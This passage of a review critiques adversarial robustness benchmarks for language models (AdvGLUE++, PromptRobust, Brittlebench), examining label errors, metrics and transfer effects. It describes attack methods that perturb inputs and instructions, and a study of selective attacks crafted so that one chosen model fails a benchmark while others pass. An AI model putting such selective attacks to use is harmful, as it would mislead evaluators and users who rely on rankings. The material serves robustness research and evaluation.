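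Some of the success rates seem to be based on very few texts. The paper highlights a 100% success rate for BERT-ATTACK against GPT-3.5, using Vicuna's texts on the second portion of MNLI. Neighbouring figures, such as 76.92% and 88.24%, match 10 out of 13 and 15 out of 17, so the 100% may well come from similarly few texts.

### Low scores or wrong labels?

A score of 23% on a yes-or-no task is strange, because guessing would give about 50%. The attacks may have transferred extremely well, or many of the altered texts may no longer have their original answers. Small changes can easily alter the correct answer on QQP and RTE, as seems to have happened with AdvGLUE's pair of questions about learning MMA. AdvGLUE's annotators rejected more than half of the word-level attacks they saw on both tasks. Wang and colleagues say their new attacks preserve meaning, but their main account of AdvGLUE++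 doesn't describe a comparable human check.

Scores for newer models add to the suspicion. Deniz and colleagues ran both sets in April 2025 on DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and ChatGPT-4o. On RTE, the four models score between 88% and 91% on AdvGLUE but only 43% to 48% on AdvGLUE++. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, gets 45% on the same AdvGLUE++ items. On the MNLI items, Llama scores 22% and DeepSeek Chat 61%, so AdvGLUE++ can separate the two models. Strong and weak models all scoring just below 50% on RTE looks more like the result of a large share of wrong labels than of equal vulnerability.

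This is an inference from the pattern of scores, and people would have to judge a sample of the items to settle it. The 24- to 32-point drops for GPT-4 probably overstate the effect of the attacks.

### Successive versions of the same model

A fixed test set seems useful for checking whether updates make a model more robust, since the questions stay the same. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, have extended this kind of study to successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, up to Qwen 3. They divide each query into an instruction and a question, sometimes with three worked examples in between, and replace these parts with altered versions in every combination. The altered questions come from AdvGLUE and the altered instructions from PromptBench, a separate collection. This gives three kinds of altered query without worked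 examples and seven with them.

Updates didn't consistently improve robustness. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had the largest relative drop in 14 of 15 comparisons without worked examples. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 did worst on most tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy on QNLI with altered instructions fell from 88.9% to 88.1% to 83.0% over three versions. The upgraded versions of the mid-sized Qwen models had larger relative drops in 11 of 15 results.

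But much of this decline has little to do with attacks. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 18.9% on unaltered film reviews, where the other two versions scored 87.4% and 74.2%. Liu and colleagues found that its replies often weren't in the required format. The April 2024 GPT-4 scored 68.5% on unaltered MNLI items when given worked examples, and 65.2% when the instruction was altered. The first version scored 87.1% and 87.7% in the same conditions, so most of the gap between the versions was already present on unaltered items.

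On some tasks, the largest Qwen models had a smaller relative drop but no higher accuracy, so a reader who saw only the drop would make the opposite mistake and think that the upgrade had helped.

Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training is partly responsible. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. Afterwards it rejected 86% of one automated method's attempts to extract forbidden content, up from 17%. Its accuracy on film reviews fell from 84% to 52%, although its RTE score rose from 2% to 17%. We can't infer what OpenAI or Meta did from one fine-tuned model, but the result shows that training against one kind of attack can damage performance on another kind of test.

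They also tested GPT-3.5 every week from early 2024. Between 12 and 19 February, its clean accuracy fell on three of the five tasks and rose on QQP. OpenAI had switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" to a new version on 16 February, so scores from the week before were for a different model.

### Making one model fail on purpose

A fixed set can mislead for reasons other than age. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) altered questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, so that one chosen model would fail while others still answered correctly. They used 285 questions and three open models of similar size. The attacks had access to each model's probabilities for the four options, and could change the question or the instruction but not the options.

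They first ran ordinary attacks, without trying to leave the other models unaffected. The table gives accuracy in percent under BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest replacement words.

| Model the attack was developed on | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59 | 74 | 69 |
| Mistral-7B | 47 | 68 | 64 |
| Qwen2-7B | 51 | 52 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 69 | 53 |

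Qwen leads on the original questions and on two of the altered sets, but Llama leads by eight points when the attack is developed on Qwen. Each attack does the most damage to the model it was developed on, which changes the ranking even though nobody intended it to. AdvGLUE's filter probably introduced the same bias against BERT and RoBERTa.

Dubrovsky and colleagues then accepted an edit only if the target answered wrongly and the reference models answered correctly. They report changes in accuracy rather than a success rate per question. When Mistral was the target, its accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen's stayed at 74% and Llama's rose from 69% to 71%. In another run, Qwen2-7B fell from 74% to 58% and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62%, overtaking it. Several other results, including the largest drops, can't be used because they compare accuracy on chemistry questions alone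 with a baseline from all 285 questions.

The wrong-label problem is probably smaller in these selective sets, because the reference models still choose the original answer after the edit. But the selection introduces the bias that Bowman and Dahl objected to, since it leaves out every edit that would have revealed a weakness in the reference models.

A saboteur might not even need the target's probabilities. Dubrovsky and colleagues also trained a separate model to write paraphrases, using those that the target got wrong and the references answered as before. This cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 10 points, to 71%. They could also raise the target's score by 5 points, though this badly hurt Llama's. The builder of a fixed robustness set can therefore favour a model by choosing items, and a reader who sees only the final questions would find it hard to tell. A ranking on such a set means little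 unless its builders say which models they developed the attacks on, and it is more reliable if the order stays the same with a different surrogate.

### Scores offered as information about deployment

The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ as a standard for testing language understanding against common textual attacks. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses three AdvGLUE++ tasks to test compressed models. The documentation for aiXamine, a testing platform run by Deniz and colleagues, makes the most direct claim about deployment, presenting AdvGLUE++ results as informing users about the risks of a deployed model "targeted by advanced adversaries".

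The platform's combined scores have risen, from 67.2 for DeepSeek Chat, the best model in April 2025, to 77.2 for Gemini 3 in the 2026 results. No scores seem to have been published for the leading models released in 2026. The rise is hard to interpret because the combined score is robust accuracy alone, which would also go up if newer models were simply better at the tasks or had been trained on AdvGLUE's published items.

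The lowest scores, 0% on both AdvGLUE's film reviews and RTE, come from a Qwen model retrained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would get about half of each right, so the model almost certainly failed to give answers in a form that the software could read. Deniz and colleagues interpret the result as a loss of robustness. Their summary table also describes AdvGLUE as "jailbreak prompts", meaning attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules, although AdvGLUE's items are ordinary classification tasks.

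Transferred attacks can support a modest claim about deployment. If the labels are right and the application resembles one of the tasks, the failure rate indicates what could happen when someone uses a free model to prepare altered texts and submits them without having probed the target. That attacker is plausible, but an advanced one would test the deployed system and keep whatever worked. A high score gives very little reassurance against this attacker. In spring 2023 a buyer could have seen GPT-4 lose only 9 points on AdvGLUE, but attacks made with three small models that anyone could download more than doubled that loss.

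## PromptRobust: altering the instruction instead of the data

AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ alter only the item a model has to judge, such as a film review. PromptRobust instead keeps the items unchanged and alters the instruction, for example "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative'".

Applications often reuse one instruction for thousands of items. A misspelled review can cost the model one answer, but a bad instruction can spoil the answer to every review that follows it. Zhu and colleagues therefore search for a single change that does damage across a whole dataset:

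$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}[f([P+\delta,\, x]);\, y]$$

Here $P$ is the instruction, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and the inner square brackets join the instruction and an item into one input. The other symbols mean what they did in the standard search. The search takes a lot of computation because the sum requires the attacker to try each candidate instruction on every item. Zhu and colleagues put the average at about 100 passes through the dataset for each altered instruction, or roughly 100,000 calls to the model for 1,000 items.

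PromptRobust first circulated as PromptBench, and Liu and colleagues used that name for the altered instructions in their study of model updates. PromptBench now refers to a wider library of evaluation software. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) kept the name when they extended the project to 12 tasks and 22 datasets, with the same seven attacks. By March 2026, Microsoft listed the library as archived and read-only.

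### How the suite reaches 4,788 prompts

PromptRobust covers eight tasks and 13 datasets. Eight of the datasets come from GLUE, including CoLA and WNLI, which AdvGLUE left out. The other five cover exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension, translation (two datasets) and mathematics problems.

PromptRobust uses four types of instruction. A task-oriented instruction states the job directly, while a role-oriented one tells the model to act as, for example, a sentiment analysis tool. Each comes either alone (zero-shot) or with three worked examples (few-shot). Zhu and colleagues tried ten instructions of each type on every dataset and attacked the three of each type that worked best, for a total of 12 per dataset for each model.

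The seven attacks work at four levels. The table shows Zhu and colleagues' examples for one instruction: "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to", followed by a topic.

| Level | Attack | Change to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | TextBugger | "instructorr", "answers" |
| Characters | DeepWordBug | "iestructor", "answex" |
| Words | TextFooler | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" |
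| Words | BERT-ATTACK | "sum" for "answer" |
| Sentences | CheckList | adds the random string "KjPJJ2a7RB" |
| Sentences | StressTest | adds "and false is not true" |
| Meaning | Translation | becomes "Compute the result of" |

Six of the attacks adapt existing methods, most of which AdvGLUE also used. For the seventh, Zhu and colleagues created new instructions instead of editing existing ones. They had GPT-4 write ten versions of an instruction in each of six languages, then machine-translated them into English.

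Twelve instructions and seven attacks make 84 altered instructions for each pairing of a model with a dataset. Five models went through the attacks, but Vicuna and Llama 2 gave meaningless output on four of the datasets, which leaves 57 pairings and 4,788 altered instructions. (The formula in the paper's footnote has a stray factor of three and would give 3,444.)

Each of the five models therefore faced attacks developed on itself, so their scores don't depend on transfer as AdvGLUE's do.

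### The results, as history

All the models are now old. The figures below are average relative drops, written as fractions (0.18 is a drop of 18%).

| Model | Average relative drop | Standard deviation | Attacks developed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.69 | 0.34 | itself |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 0.51 | 0.39 | itself |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.26 | itself |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.13 | 0.19 | itself |
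| Flan-UL2 | 0.08 | 0.14 | itself |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.21 | ChatGPT |

For the last four models, the standard deviation across attacks, instructions and datasets is larger than the average. Many altered instructions had little effect, some lowered the score a great deal, and a few raised it, so ChatGPT's average of 0.18 doesn't mean that a typical altered instruction lowered its score by 18%. GPT-4's average comes almost entirely from the two word-level attacks, at 0.18 and 0.27. None of the other five attacks exceeded 0.03.

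Vicuna's 0.69 is hard to interpret. With unaltered instructions, it classified only 21% of film reviews correctly, when guessing would get about half right, so many of its replies were probably in a form the scoring software couldn't use. If so, altering an instruction could easily raise its score. When Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna the instructions that BERT-ATTACK had developed on T5, its average relative drop was −1.39, meaning its score more than doubled.

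Llama 2 was similarly uneven. It scored 90% on film reviews and lost 24% of that score under attack. On QQP, the task of spotting duplicate questions, it started at 23% and lost 59% of that score.

Stronger models also give unusable replies. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's altered items while altering the instructions too. It got 66.9% of the items right with ordinary instructions, but 10.7% with instructions altered by TextFooler, including 2% on film reviews and 0% on RTE. Both are tasks with two possible answers, so a model that was guessing would get about half right, and GPT-4 had probably stopped answering in the required form. That is still a failure for an application, though software can detect a reply that isn't a permitted label more easily than a wrong label.

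The average relative drop was 0.21 for instructions with worked examples and 0.33 to 0.34 for those without, perhaps because the attacks did not alter the examples, which still showed the model what to do. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) objects that PromptRobust treats a prompt as undifferentiated text, even though its parts, such as the directive, the role and the output format, differ in how vulnerable they are.

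### Is the word-level figure 39%?

Zhu and colleagues say in their introduction that word-level attacks cause an average drop of 39% across all tasks. They give 33% in their discussion of the results, and their table lists 31% for TextFooler and 33% for BERT-ATTACK. The 31% to 33% range is the one to quote because it comes with a breakdown by dataset.

The paper doesn't explain the higher figure, but weighting may contribute to it. Giving each of the six models equal weight produces 39% for TextFooler and 43% for BERT-ATTACK. Without Vicuna and Llama 2, the same calculation gives roughly 21% and 25%. Any single figure for word-level attacks therefore depends heavily on these two models, which often failed even without an attack.

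### GPT-4 faced ChatGPT's attacks

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with the instructions they had altered to attack ChatGPT, because running the search on GPT-4 would have taken too many calls and cost too much. ChatGPT's 0.18 comes from an attack built for ChatGPT, while GPT-4's 0.08 comes from the same attack transferred to a different model, so the difference is not evidence that GPT-4 was more robust.

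Attacks generally transferred poorly between the other models. Instructions that BERT-ATTACK developed on ChatGPT lowered ChatGPT's performance by 34%, compared with 18% for those developed on T5 and 15% for those developed on UL2. A direct attack on GPT-4 would probably have done more damage than the transferred one, but we can't estimate how much more from these figures.

Zhu and colleagues also gave T5 and UL2 the most damaging of ChatGPT's instructions, which allows a fairer comparison. Averaged over the seven attacks, T5 lost about 3%, UL2 about 2% and GPT-4 8%. GPT-4 therefore did worst of the three on these instructions, although the main results put it level with UL2 as the most robust model. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was fragile either, because OpenAI built both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and attacks may transfer better between such closely related models.

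### Would a user make these mistakes?

If the altered instructions resemble users' own slips, as Zhu and colleagues intend, the drops describe a problem that people meet every day.

Their main support is a human study in which five evaluators judged whether 100 altered instructions kept the meaning of the originals. On average, they judged that at least 85% did. The main text describes this figure as the share of subjects who agreed, but the appendix describes it as an average over evaluators and attacks. The study left out the sentence-level attacks, on the grounds that they only add text.

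This is reasonable evidence that most of the alterations preserve meaning, although the evaluators saw the original alongside the altered version, and a model is given only the latter.

The evaluators judged whether the altered instructions kept their meaning, not whether users were likely to make such mistakes. One instruction they accepted asks a "grammar evaluation Lool" to "deciRe if it is grammXatically correct". Anyone can understand it, but people rarely put capital letters in the middle of words. Some of the published examples change the meaning. Few users would ask a model to "calculate the address" to a mathematics problem, and if a model is told to "calculate the sum" and adds up the numbers, it is following the instruction.

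Zhu and colleagues also recalculated the drops without the instructions that people had found unacceptable. The average drop fell only from 0.31 to 0.29 for TextFooler and from 0.33 to 0.31 for BERT-ATTACK. Taken at face value, this means changes of meaning explain little of the drops. But the average for CheckList, which the human study left out, rose from 0.12 to 0.16, so something besides the evaluators' judgements must differ between the two sets of results. The paper doesn't explain how judgements on 100 instructions were used to filter thousands.

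A larger difficulty remains even if every alteration is acceptable. Write $d(\delta)$ for the relative drop that a slip $\delta$ causes and $p(\delta)$ for how often users make it. Then

$$\text{everyday harm} = \sum_{\delta} p(\delta)\, d(\delta), \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{\delta}\, d(\delta)$$

The search looks for the second quantity. Suppose there are 100 possible slips in an instruction, all equally likely, and 99 do nothing while one halves the model's accuracy. A search that tries them all finds a 50% drop, but one random slip lowers accuracy by only 0.5% on average. If all 100 slips halved the accuracy, the search would find the same 50% drop. Zhu and colleagues collected no data on $p(\delta)$, so we can't use their results to tell these two situations apart.

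With millions of users, somebody will still make the rare slip, and if it is in an instruction applied to thousands of items, it will do a lot of harm. But developers usually write such instructions, and they can try them on a few items first and would probably notice if accuracy had halved. A user typing a question into a chatbot has less reason to test it, but a slip there affects fewer answers.

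Real requests often don't divide neatly into an instruction and a dataset. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) raise this problem with robustness studies that focus on instructions for whole tasks, which they argue miss much of the diversity of what users ask.

The translated instructions come closest to what another person might write, and they lowered performance by 22% on average. Part of that drop may come from Zhu and colleagues' decision to attack the three best of ten instructions, since even a good replacement would tend to score lower than the one it replaced. That decision could also have made the drop smaller. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable when the style changed. If this holds for PromptRobust's instructions,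 the best three would lose less performance than ordinary ones.

A small drop under attack is more informative about ordinary typos than a large one. The two typo attacks lowered UL2's performance by only 4% and 3%, even after searching for damaging typos, so ordinary typos of the same kind probably lower it less. ChatGPT's 14% drop under TextBugger doesn't show how much everyday typos would affect it. Measuring that requires typos that weren't selected for damage, such as Brittlebench's.

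It also isn't obvious who would use the instructions found by search in a real attack. Outsiders can usually supply data to a deployed system but can't edit the developer's instruction. Someone who could edit it wouldn't need to search for a harmful synonym, because they could tell the model to do something else.

### Making models less sensitive to the instruction

Later work has had some success against this kind of attack. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5-large. They took six PromptBench instructions for each of three GLUE tasks and altered them with TextFooler and DeepWordBug. Their search kept the most damaging change at each step until it ran out of queries, and it could not change the answer labels.

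Self-denoising is the simplest remedy. The model sees a few example repairs, then restores the damaged instruction before following it. In a repeated version, the model keeps revising its repair until the text stops changing, up to five times. Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to make these repairs, using 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean text.

One alternative, ensembling, has the model write several versions of the instruction and takes a majority vote over the answers. Representation alignment trains the model so that a damaged instruction produces nearly the same internal representations as the clean one. Perplexity smoothing replaces important words with ones that make the instruction more predictable to a language model.

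| Remedy | Relative drop, TextFooler | Relative drop, DeepWordBug | Average reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.077 | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 | −16.3% |
| Ensembling | 0.130 | 0.037 | 33.3% |
| Representation alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising, once | 0.130 | 0.016 | 41.7% |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 0.125 | 0.015 | 44.3% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and repeated | 0.072 | 0.030 | 59.2% |

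Repeated self-denoising without fine-tuning removed about 80% of the damage from typos but only 28% from word swaps, as one would expect if the model can recover the original word from a typo but not from a bad synonym. Agrawal and colleagues also found that instructions further in meaning from the original tended to cause larger drops in performance, which again suggests that some of TextFooler's success comes from giving the model a different instruction.

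The fine-tuned version has the best average, but its training pairs came from AdvGLUE and PromptBench, and PromptBench also supplied the test instructions. Some of its advantage may therefore come from familiarity with PromptBench. The attacks also seem to have targeted the undefended models. An adaptive attacker would look for changes that self-denoising fails to repair, and these results don't show how well it would work against such an attacker.

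Repairing an instruction doesn't help a user who phrases it differently. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested whether training can make models less sensitive to phrasing, using ready-made instruction templates from a public collection. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from unfamiliar tasks. Using a single template in each batch of training examples, one of the simplest methods, was the most reliable for the smaller models. It raised the smallest Llama model's score on its worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale where 1 means the output matches the reference answer. Two more elaborate methods, which explicitly penalize inconsistency, often did no better.

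The gap between the best and worst template still came to 40–57% of performance under every method. No one had searched for templates that would lower performance, so this is better evidence than PromptRobust's that ordinary differences in wording can matter a great deal, at least for small models. But the gap compares extremes, and a user with an average template would lose less.

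## Brittlebench: typos and rewording on eight benchmarks

Unlike PromptRobust, Brittlebench makes its changes by preset rules, regardless of how the model responds. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Romanou and colleagues apply 15 kinds of change to eight existing tests. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), MathQA (mathematics problems), LogiQA (logic puzzles) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The other two are HumanEval (writing short programs) and GSM8K (multi-step school mathematics problems).

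Tests of this kind predate chat models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) added random errors to the inputs of BERT and three other models. They considered attacks found by search to be worst cases that seldom occur in practice. One wrong character per text lowered scores by 8 to 18 points on average, depending on the model and task, and four errors lowered them only a few points more. ELMo, the only model that built its representations of words from characters, lost the least on every task.

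### Four groups of changes

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | typos; deleted stop words (common words such as "the"); spaces around punctuation; runs of extra spaces; merged words; split words |
| Padding | five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Augmentation | an added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | new vocabulary, new grammar or a free rewrite, all written by GPT-4o |

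Brittlebench's default settings are harsh for a test of ordinary typing. Each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and one to ten extra spaces follow about one character in ten. These errors are random but may not be typical, and Romanou and colleagues give no data on how often users make them. The rates matter because accuracy fell fairly steadily for two large open models as the questions contained more typos.

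### Do the questions survive?

Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 compare 2,400 altered questions with the originals to check that the original answers were still correct. GPT-5 found a problem in five, so the published figure of 99.8% is the share with no problem found. The check covered the six multiple-choice tests and the four changes most likely to ruin a question (typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words). The failures involved logical words, relations between quantities or notation, such as a break inside "greater than".

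Three experts also judged 35 questions for each combination of test and change, and their judgements matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. GPT-5 almost never reported a problem, so nearly all of the other 6% must be questions the experts considered damaged. The paper doesn't give the experts' own preservation rate, but these figures suggest it is nearer 94% than 99.8%. That difference matters because many of Brittlebench's accuracy drops are only a few points.

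Other checks, using different standards, have given lower figures. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that applies 68 kinds of edit to text. When Tran used a Llama model to check whether the edited text kept its original meaning, 74% of word-level edits and all the padding passed. But he used only six source texts, and an edit can alter a question's meaning without changing its answer.

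In a study by Moradi and Samwald, 20 people judged that 94% of texts with typos, repeated words or altered verb forms kept their meaning, but only 39% of those with deleted words, synonyms, negations or reordered words did. The study deleted words at random, while Brittlebench deletes only stop words, which is less likely to change the meaning. The 39% therefore probably understates how well Brittlebench's deletions preserve meaning.

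### Splitting the variance

A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of how it is worded. Romanou and colleagues separate these two causes by asking each question in every wording and recording 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The example below has two questions and four wordings.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
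| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Write $p_i$ for the share of wordings under which item $i$ is right and $\mu$ for the share of all answers that are right, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. The variance of a set of ones and zeros is $\mu(1-\mu)$, and it splits into two averages over the items:

$$\underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{avg}\,(p_i-\mu)^2}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{avg}\; p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

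The two sides are equal because the first average is $\operatorname{avg}(p_i^2) - \mu^2$ and the second is $\mu - \operatorname{avg}(p_i^2)$, so the $\operatorname{avg}(p_i^2)$ terms cancel when the averages are added.

In the example, the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The two items' shares, 1 and 0.5, each lie 0.25 from the mean, so item difficulty is 0.25² = 0.0625. Item 1 never changes, so its variance across prompts is 0, while item 2's is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Prompt sensitivity is the average of these, 0.125, or two thirds of the total. Romanou and colleagues call this fraction the brittleness score. To score a model across several tests, they sum each component over the tests before dividing.

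The brittleness score is about one half for most of the open models and above one quarter for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

A model can have a higher brittleness score even when its answers to the same items change between right and wrong less often, contrary to what Romanou and colleagues say. If a strong model gets 98 of 100 questions right under every wording and the other two right half the time, its brittleness score is 51%. A weaker model that gets 50 always right, 30 always wrong and 20 right half the time has ten times as many unstable questions but scores only 21%, because its many consistent failures increase the item-difficulty component of the total. The size of the prompt component, before division by the total, would better indicate how often answers change.

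The score also depends on which changes the testers include, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. A harsher set would raise it for every model.

### One run per wording

A model may give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. If the model is equally likely to get item 2 right or wrong, one run of each wording could easily produce the grid above even though the wording has no effect. The paper's full derivation therefore includes a third component for variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so they can't estimate this component. They assume it is small and describe the prompt component as an upper limit.

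That is a fair description, but it leaves the true figure unknown. The paper reports running Claude at temperature zero, which makes output nearly repeatable, but mentions no such setting for GPT-5. Running the unaltered questions several times would show how much the answers vary on their own. This variation matters less for average accuracy, since random gains and losses tend to cancel over thousands of questions.

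### Results by group

The table gives each model's accuracy on the unaltered multiple-choice questions and its largest drop within each group, in percentage points. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Unaltered | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
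| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Paraphrases did little harm to performance except for GPT-5, and both Llama 3.1 models did better on all three kinds of paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. If so, the result doesn't show that models cope well with the ways people rephrase questions.

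Word-level changes lowered every model's score. The larger Qwen models lost slightly less than the smaller ones, but the 32B model still lost 7.5 points. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested small open models on noisy versions of similar benchmarks, found no clear link between size and robustness.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, comes from putting quotation marks around the prompts for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy fell to 21.9%, and to 10.7% when the prompt also included worked examples, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scoring software accepts only an answer inside a specified tag, so many of these failures are probably due to missing tags. GPT-5 also scored oddly low on unaltered questions, below Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model. The minimal reasoning setting may be the reason, and the result is weak evidence of how GPT-5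 performs at full strength.

### The largest drop in each group

The word-level figures for Claude and GPT-5 come from different changes. Claude lost 6.49 points to runs of extra spaces and 4.28 to typos, while GPT-5 lost 4.50 to the spaces and 9.32 to typos. Across all six word-level changes, Claude lost an average of 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. These averages are better estimates of the harm from a change chosen at random from the six.

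Taking the largest drop in each group also tends to make groups with fewer changes look less harmful, because a maximum tends to rise with the number of changes tried. There are six word-level changes and three of each other kind.

Romanou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the six tests. The 95% interval for the word-level drop is 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These intervals overlap too much to show which model is more sensitive.

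Combining changes can do far more damage. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen 3 8B's accuracy by about 45 points, and the order of the changes affected the result.

### Rankings

A single change to the questions altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any reordering, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores, and Brittlebench does not compare it with how often rerunning the original questions would alter the ranking.

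Romanou and colleagues also report rank correlations, which measure how much the models' ranking changed. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same. With six models, swapping one neighbouring pair gives 0.94, and if every model swaps with a neighbour the result is 0.83. The average correlation was 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for line breaks, the lowest of all. Noise may explain some of the typo result, but line breaks moved models further than swaps between neighbours could.

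### Programs with broken code

Word-level changes cut HumanEval scores to nearly zero. Qwen 3 32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the errors into their code, for example writing "numbe r" for a variable called "number", so the programs wouldn't run.

This is a weak test of sensitivity to wording, because the changes affected the code in the prompt as well as the English description of the task. The 99.8% check didn't cover HumanEval. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) avoids the problem by putting typos only in the description, so the code stays valid.

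On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5% but lowered Llama's by only 4.5 points, and the augmented prompts raised Llama's accuracy by 11.8 points.

### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

Romanou and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 handles typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces better when asked to reason step by step. Reasoning reduced the average drop in accuracy from 2.79 points to 2.38, or by about 15%. (They report 17%, but they divided by the wrong figure.) Reasoning improved accuracy in general by more than it reduced the drop. Out of 83,870 answers, it corrected 3,413 and made 1,454 right ones wrong.

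Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, GPT-5.4, on GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense. They changed one character in 10% of the words, a much lower rate than Brittlebench's. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| GPT-5.4 | Unaltered | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
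|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| Reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Reasoning made the damage worse here. The gap in the middle column is about 23 answers out of 400, with 100 questions from each test, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But together with the small benefit for Claude, it is good evidence that reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from typos.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trace much of the problem to tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a model's input. A typo breaks a familiar word into unusual fragments. Adding "um" or "you know" lengthens the prompt but leaves the other words intact, and it had almost no effect on the four open models they studied. This fits ELMo's small losses in 2021.

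Some of the drop on GSM8K occurs simply because character swaps change the numbers in a problem. Of the questions they had previously answered correctly, the open models got 77% wrong when a swap affected a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. Turning 48 into 84 changes the problem, and no reader could recover the original. These cases don't preserve the label, so the drops on mathematics overstate the effect of typos. Brittlebench's typo rule excludes equations and mathematical expressions.

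Recent models also differ in how well they handle altered programming questions. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict the output of short programs. When the programs' inputs were changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to about 80%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%. Changing the input can change the correct output, so this test measures whether a model can follow the program rather than whether it tolerates noise.

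### Changed answers and lost accuracy

A model can change many of its answers while its accuracy hardly moves. Suppose that, out of $N$ questions, $a$ answers go from right to wrong, $b$ go from wrong to right, and $c$ go from one wrong answer to another. Then

$$\text{accuracy drop} = \frac{a-b}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{a+b+c}{N}$$

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, measured both. They gave four small models 100 items from each of three sources: biomedical research questions, medical exam questions and tweets about Covid vaccines. In one condition, they put a false health claim before the question, with a note that the evidence didn't support the claim. In the other, they replaced medical terms with everyday words.

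The false claims lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and the everyday words lowered it by 1.4. Under the false claims, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 nano each changed about 19.5% of their 300 answers, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points and GPT-4.1 nano's by 8. Zhao and Yang explain that GPT-4.1 nano more often turned correct answers into wrong ones, while Qwen more often replaced one wrong answer with another.

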